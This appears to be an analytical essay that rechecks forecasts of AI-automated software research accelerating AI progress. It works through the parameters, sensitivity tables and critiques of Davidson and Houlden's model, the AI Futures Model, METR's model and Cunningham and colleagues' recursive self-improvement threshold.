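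Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 in their simulations, with a median of 8, which is lower than most of these estimates. They expect weaker AI systems to have made many of the easy improvements before full automation. At λ = 0.6, their range would correspond to a labour share between 0.13 and 0.64, with 0.38 at the median.

The simulations draw the initial speedup directly from this range instead of calculating it from α and λ. Lowering λ therefore changes how progress develops later, but not the initial speedup.

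### How r goes from 1.4 to 1.2

After the initial jump, progress accelerates if r, the returns to software research, is above 1. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. They then make five adjustments:

| Adjustment | Factor | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1.4 |
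| A better model is worth more than extra copies (q = 2) | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Software also improves after the main stage of training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers can't move to larger hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find before full automation | × 0.7 | 1.2 |

The 9/16 is the ratio of two measured doubling times. Epoch AI found that training efficiency for image recognition doubled every 9 months. OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months when the level of ability was held fixed, which leaves out methods that help only on larger hardware. Davidson and Houlden use the slower rate because hardware would stay the same size in the simulated period.

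For the last step, they assume that software can improve tenfold about ten more times, and that r falls steadily to zero along the way. Three of those tenfold improvements would happen by 2030, which would lower r by 0.5, or 30%.

Each of these steps multiplies r by a fixed factor, so the final value of r is proportional to q. By our arithmetic, r is about 0.6 times q, and progress accelerates only if q is above roughly 1.7. Davidson and Houlden take that value of q from toy machine-learning experiments, and some of the other estimates are higher and some are lower.

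### What q does to the pace

We assume software doubles ten times and r stays constant. We use the median p of 0.3 and the median initial speedup of 8, which shortens the first doubling from 3 months to 11 days.

- At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 9% longer than the one before. All ten take almost six months, and software then improves at 41% of its initial pace.
- At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before. All ten take just under three months, and the pace has doubled.

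This comparison understates the effect of q, because the starting point of one software doubling every 3 months also assumes q = 2. Software would double every 5.3 months at q = 1.14 and every 2.4 months at q = 2.5. Ten software doublings would also mean a 440-fold gain in training efficiency at q = 1.14, but only a 16-fold gain at q = 2.5.

A fairer test is the time needed for a fixed amount of progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growing compute, so achieving three years of AI progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software improvements. If training efficiency doubles every six months, that is 12 doublings. The table shows how long these doublings would take with an initial speedup of 8 and a ceiling 11 years of progress away, with r falling steadily towards zero. For the chance of acceleration, we kept the width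 of Davidson and Houlden's range for r, a factor of three on either side of the median.

| Basis for q | q | r at the start | Chance that progress accelerates | Time for three years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's recheck, quality only | 1.14 | 0.7 | 33% | 26 months |
| Toy experiments | 1.7 | 1.0 | 51% | 11 months |
| Redwood Research's bundle | 1.8 | 1.1 | 54% | 10 months |
| Value used in the forecast | 2.0 | 1.2 | 58% | 7 months |
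| Human productivity studies | 2.5 | 1.5 | 68% | 4 months |

The lowest and highest values of q differ by a factor of 2.2, and the corresponding times differ by a factor of six. Even in the slowest case, three years of progress takes less than three years, because the initial jump has only partly worn off. The q in the first row is probably too low here, because it reflects only quality. Without that row, the times range from 4 to 11 months.

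At the median, r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after less than two years' worth of progress. The pace peaks at about 1.3 times its initial level, so almost all of the projected gain comes from the initial speedup rather than from later acceleration. At q = 2.5, the pace roughly quadruples before falling.

### Can copies alone sustain acceleration?

In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden estimate r by counting only improvements that let the same chips run more copies, so they don't have to convert quality into copies. A fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of between two and four, so they lower the starting value from 1.4 to about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to allow for other ways to save compute, such as distillation, lower numerical precision and using smaller models for easier tasks. They conclude that r is fairly likely to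 be above 1 even if quality does not improve.

The appendix leaves out the three downward adjustments from the main estimate. Applying all of them multiplies r by 0.3 and lowers the range to between 0.3 and 0.6. Each doubling of software would then take between 15% and 62% longer than the last.

Some of the adjustments should arguably be smaller here. For example, fixed experiment compute might matter less, because many ways of reducing the compute needed to run models require few large experiments. But without that adjustment, r would still be only 0.4 to 0.8. The hardware adjustment is harder to avoid because it corrects a measurement that both estimates use. We therefore think the quality-free check supports the opposite conclusion. On Davidson and Houlden's own assumptions, a developer that only ran more and more copies would get an initial speedup that faded, and would need better researchers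 to sustain acceleration.

### The headline probabilities

Davidson and Houlden draw the initial speedup, r, p and the distance to the ceiling at random from their ranges and simulate progress many times. They find about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress at least ten. Growing compute would add to these figures.

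We can check how much the feedback loop contributes by leaving it out. If the initial speedup stayed constant until software reached its ceiling, three years of progress in one year would require software to improve six times as fast as before. Given the range of 2 to 32 for the initial speedup, that is 60% likely. The next table compares all four published results with this calculation.

| Outcome | Davidson and Houlden's simulations | Initial speedup only |
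|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 3 years of progress in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress in 1 year | 18% | 10% |
| At least 10 years of progress in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The first result would therefore be almost the same without any feedback. Progress accelerates after the initial jump in some simulations and slows down in others, and for this outcome the two roughly cancel out. A lower q would make more simulations slow down and upset that balance. The feedback matters much more for short bursts of very fast progress, which the initial speedup could rarely or never produce by itself.

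The effect of each input also shows how useful a better estimate of it would be. In the following table, we vary one input at a time across Davidson and Houlden's range, keep the others at their medians, and report the time needed for three years of progress.

| Input | Values | Low value | Median | High value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup | 2, 8, 32 | 30 months | 7 months | 2 months |
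| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4, 1.2, 3.6 | centuries | 7 months | 2.5 months |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress | 6, 11, 16 | 10 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Effect of doubling headcount (p) | 0.15, 0.3, 0.6 | 8 months | 7 months | 6 months |

The value of p hardly matters once the initial speedup and r are fixed. It changes how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, but at r = 1.2 progress does little of either. λ still matters because, under the formula, raising it from 0.3 to 1 would more than triple the initial speedup. The simulations don't show this effect because they draw λ and the initial speedup separately. Davidson and Houlden also draw p and r separately because, they say, their best evidence is about r itself.

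In one of two tested changes to the model, developers use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, because runs of a fixed length would hold back progress as it accelerates. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, training time has to halve, which uses up one doubling of software. This barely changes the results. The chance of three years of progress in one year stays at 57%, and the chance of ten years in one is 19%.

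The other change makes the speedup build up gradually over five years instead of arriving all at once. It also raises the median r to 1.7 and the median distance to the ceiling to 14 years, because the simulation starts earlier. The chance of three years of progress in one year rises only to 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. The ten-year result is therefore far more sensitive to assumptions about returns and limits.

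### How much evidence is behind the inputs?

One reader of the forecast worried that its formal presentation would make people overestimate the evidence. Much of the estimate for the initial speedup comes from five employees' guesses, and the reader found no justification for the value of λ. The reader's main example was the distance to the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden suggest that better data could make learning between 3 and 300 times more efficient, and the reader asked what ruled out 3,000 or 3 million.

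To estimate the ceiling, Davidson and Houlden start by assuming that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 operations, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at two to six factors of ten. They then add four to ten more for ways to improve on human learning, such as more relevant data, faster communication between copies and better learning algorithms, though most of these additions are guesses.

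Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several angles. The equations and simulations let other people see what the guesses imply and try their own. He had interviewed people about possible improvements beyond the human brain and asked others to review the results. He agreed that the guesses about the ceiling were still especially weak, and said it would be fair to use a much wider range, which would give more weight to very large explosions. He also removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper's forecast.

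He disagreed that the paper contains no evidence about the size of an explosion. Its estimates allow r to be below 1 from the start, in which case progress would soon slow. Ten years of progress would also require about ten tenfold gains in efficiency, more than many technologies have achieved in their history.

Another participant argued that a calculation is only as accurate as its worst input, so a rough overall guess might be better than a model. Judging by our sensitivity table, this depends on the question. A poor estimate of the ceiling has little effect on how soon three years of progress would arrive, but a large effect on the chance of ten years of progress in one year, because the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away in 40% of the simulations, which rules that outcome out. Widening the range, as the criticism implies we should, would mostly change the 20% figure and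 barely change the 60% figure.

The guesses about the initial speedup deserve more scrutiny because the 60% figure depends directly on them. Doubling the whole range would raise the figure in our version without feedback to 85%, and halving it would lower that figure to 35%.

### Sensitivity of the AI Futures Model

The model that replaced *AI 2027*'s forecasts has no q, but its results still depend heavily on how fast AI quality improves. According to notes on its sensitivity analysis in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the taste slope (the rate at which AI's research taste improves) is a major influence on the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence.

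The model's formula shows what the forecasters' different settings imply. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the speedup would take the following time compared with the one before:

| Estimate | Change in time per doubling |
|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 11% shorter |

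The last three rows use Lifland's December values for everything except taste. The differences are small for a single doubling, but they determine whether progress accelerates, as q does in Davidson and Houlden's model.

In 17% of Lifland's December simulations, the doublings sped up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* forecast. The full model, which also includes growing compute and better coding, gives a 38% chance that the transition from a superhuman coder to superintelligence would be at least as fast as *AI 2027*'s median. Davidson and Houlden estimate that their model gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the *AI 2027* scenario. The 20% and 38% figures are not directly comparable, because Davidson and Houlden's model holds compute fixed.

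The notes list other values that could stretch the transition beyond six and a half years. These include how much a tenfold cut in experiment compute slows research, how much better top researchers are than median ones, and how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour, but not the parallel exponent. The 90% interval for research speed with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the current pace. At the low end, adding automated coders could at most double the pace without more experiments or better taste.

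The model projects when coding will be fully automated by extrapolating AI's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. The projected date depends most on a different assumption, about whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. According to METR, changing this one parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

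The simpler model that METR built in response has 8 parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizons. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032. That date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much better AI must become to automate more tasks, while the other parameters have modest effects. The model does not treat research taste as a separate skill, so these results apply to when automation arrives, not to how fast progress would be afterwards.

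### Is the feedback already self-sustaining?

AI systems already help to develop their successors, so recent data can show how close the feedback loop is to sustaining an acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that it is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger. In their model, progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or compute if:

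return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They put the return to research at 1 (Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 for the same term), because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, which makes the third term 6.5.

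The second term must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the system card of another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, we calculate that the loop has 56% of the strength it needs.

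The fourfold figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues note that it is self-reported, and that research effort also depends on inputs other than labour. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. But an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase in the gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth 17%, which is above the threshold.

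The result also depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain per year but also cite Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold for all stages of training. At tenfold, with the same growth in inputs, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% per point, so the observed 9% would be enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

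#### A second route to the threshold for q

The same paper allows an independent estimate of q. Cunningham and colleagues describe effective AI labour as inference compute multiplied by capability raised to the power γ. They derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from earlier work on trading training compute for inference compute. Multiplying this by 6.5 gives a q of about 1 to 2.

Substituting q into their condition gives:

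return to research × share of research spending on inference × q > 1

With a return to research of 1, today's loop could sustain itself at the top of this range only if inference made up more than half of research spending. At the bottom, inference would have to make up nearly all of it. After full automation, the spending share of inference would play the same role as the labour share α. If that share were 0.5, q would have to be above 2. Davidson and Houlden's adjustments gave a threshold of 1.7, so the two models nearly agree on how valuable quality has to be. They also share some weaknesses, since both rely on returns to research estimated from past growth and treat quality as a multiple of headcount.

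#### When algorithms need more compute

Both thresholds rest on the assumption that new algorithms would keep making AI more capable if training compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, new algorithms would have no effect until developers had enough compute to use them. An acceleration driven by software alone would then stop, no matter how many researchers the developer ran or how good they were.

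Davidson and Houlden's factor of 9/16 allows for a mild version of this problem. But the historical pattern may also reflect researchers' goals. While compute was growing quickly, they had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. With fixed compute, they might look for other methods.

In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list shortages of data, compute and experiments that could end an acceleration early, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
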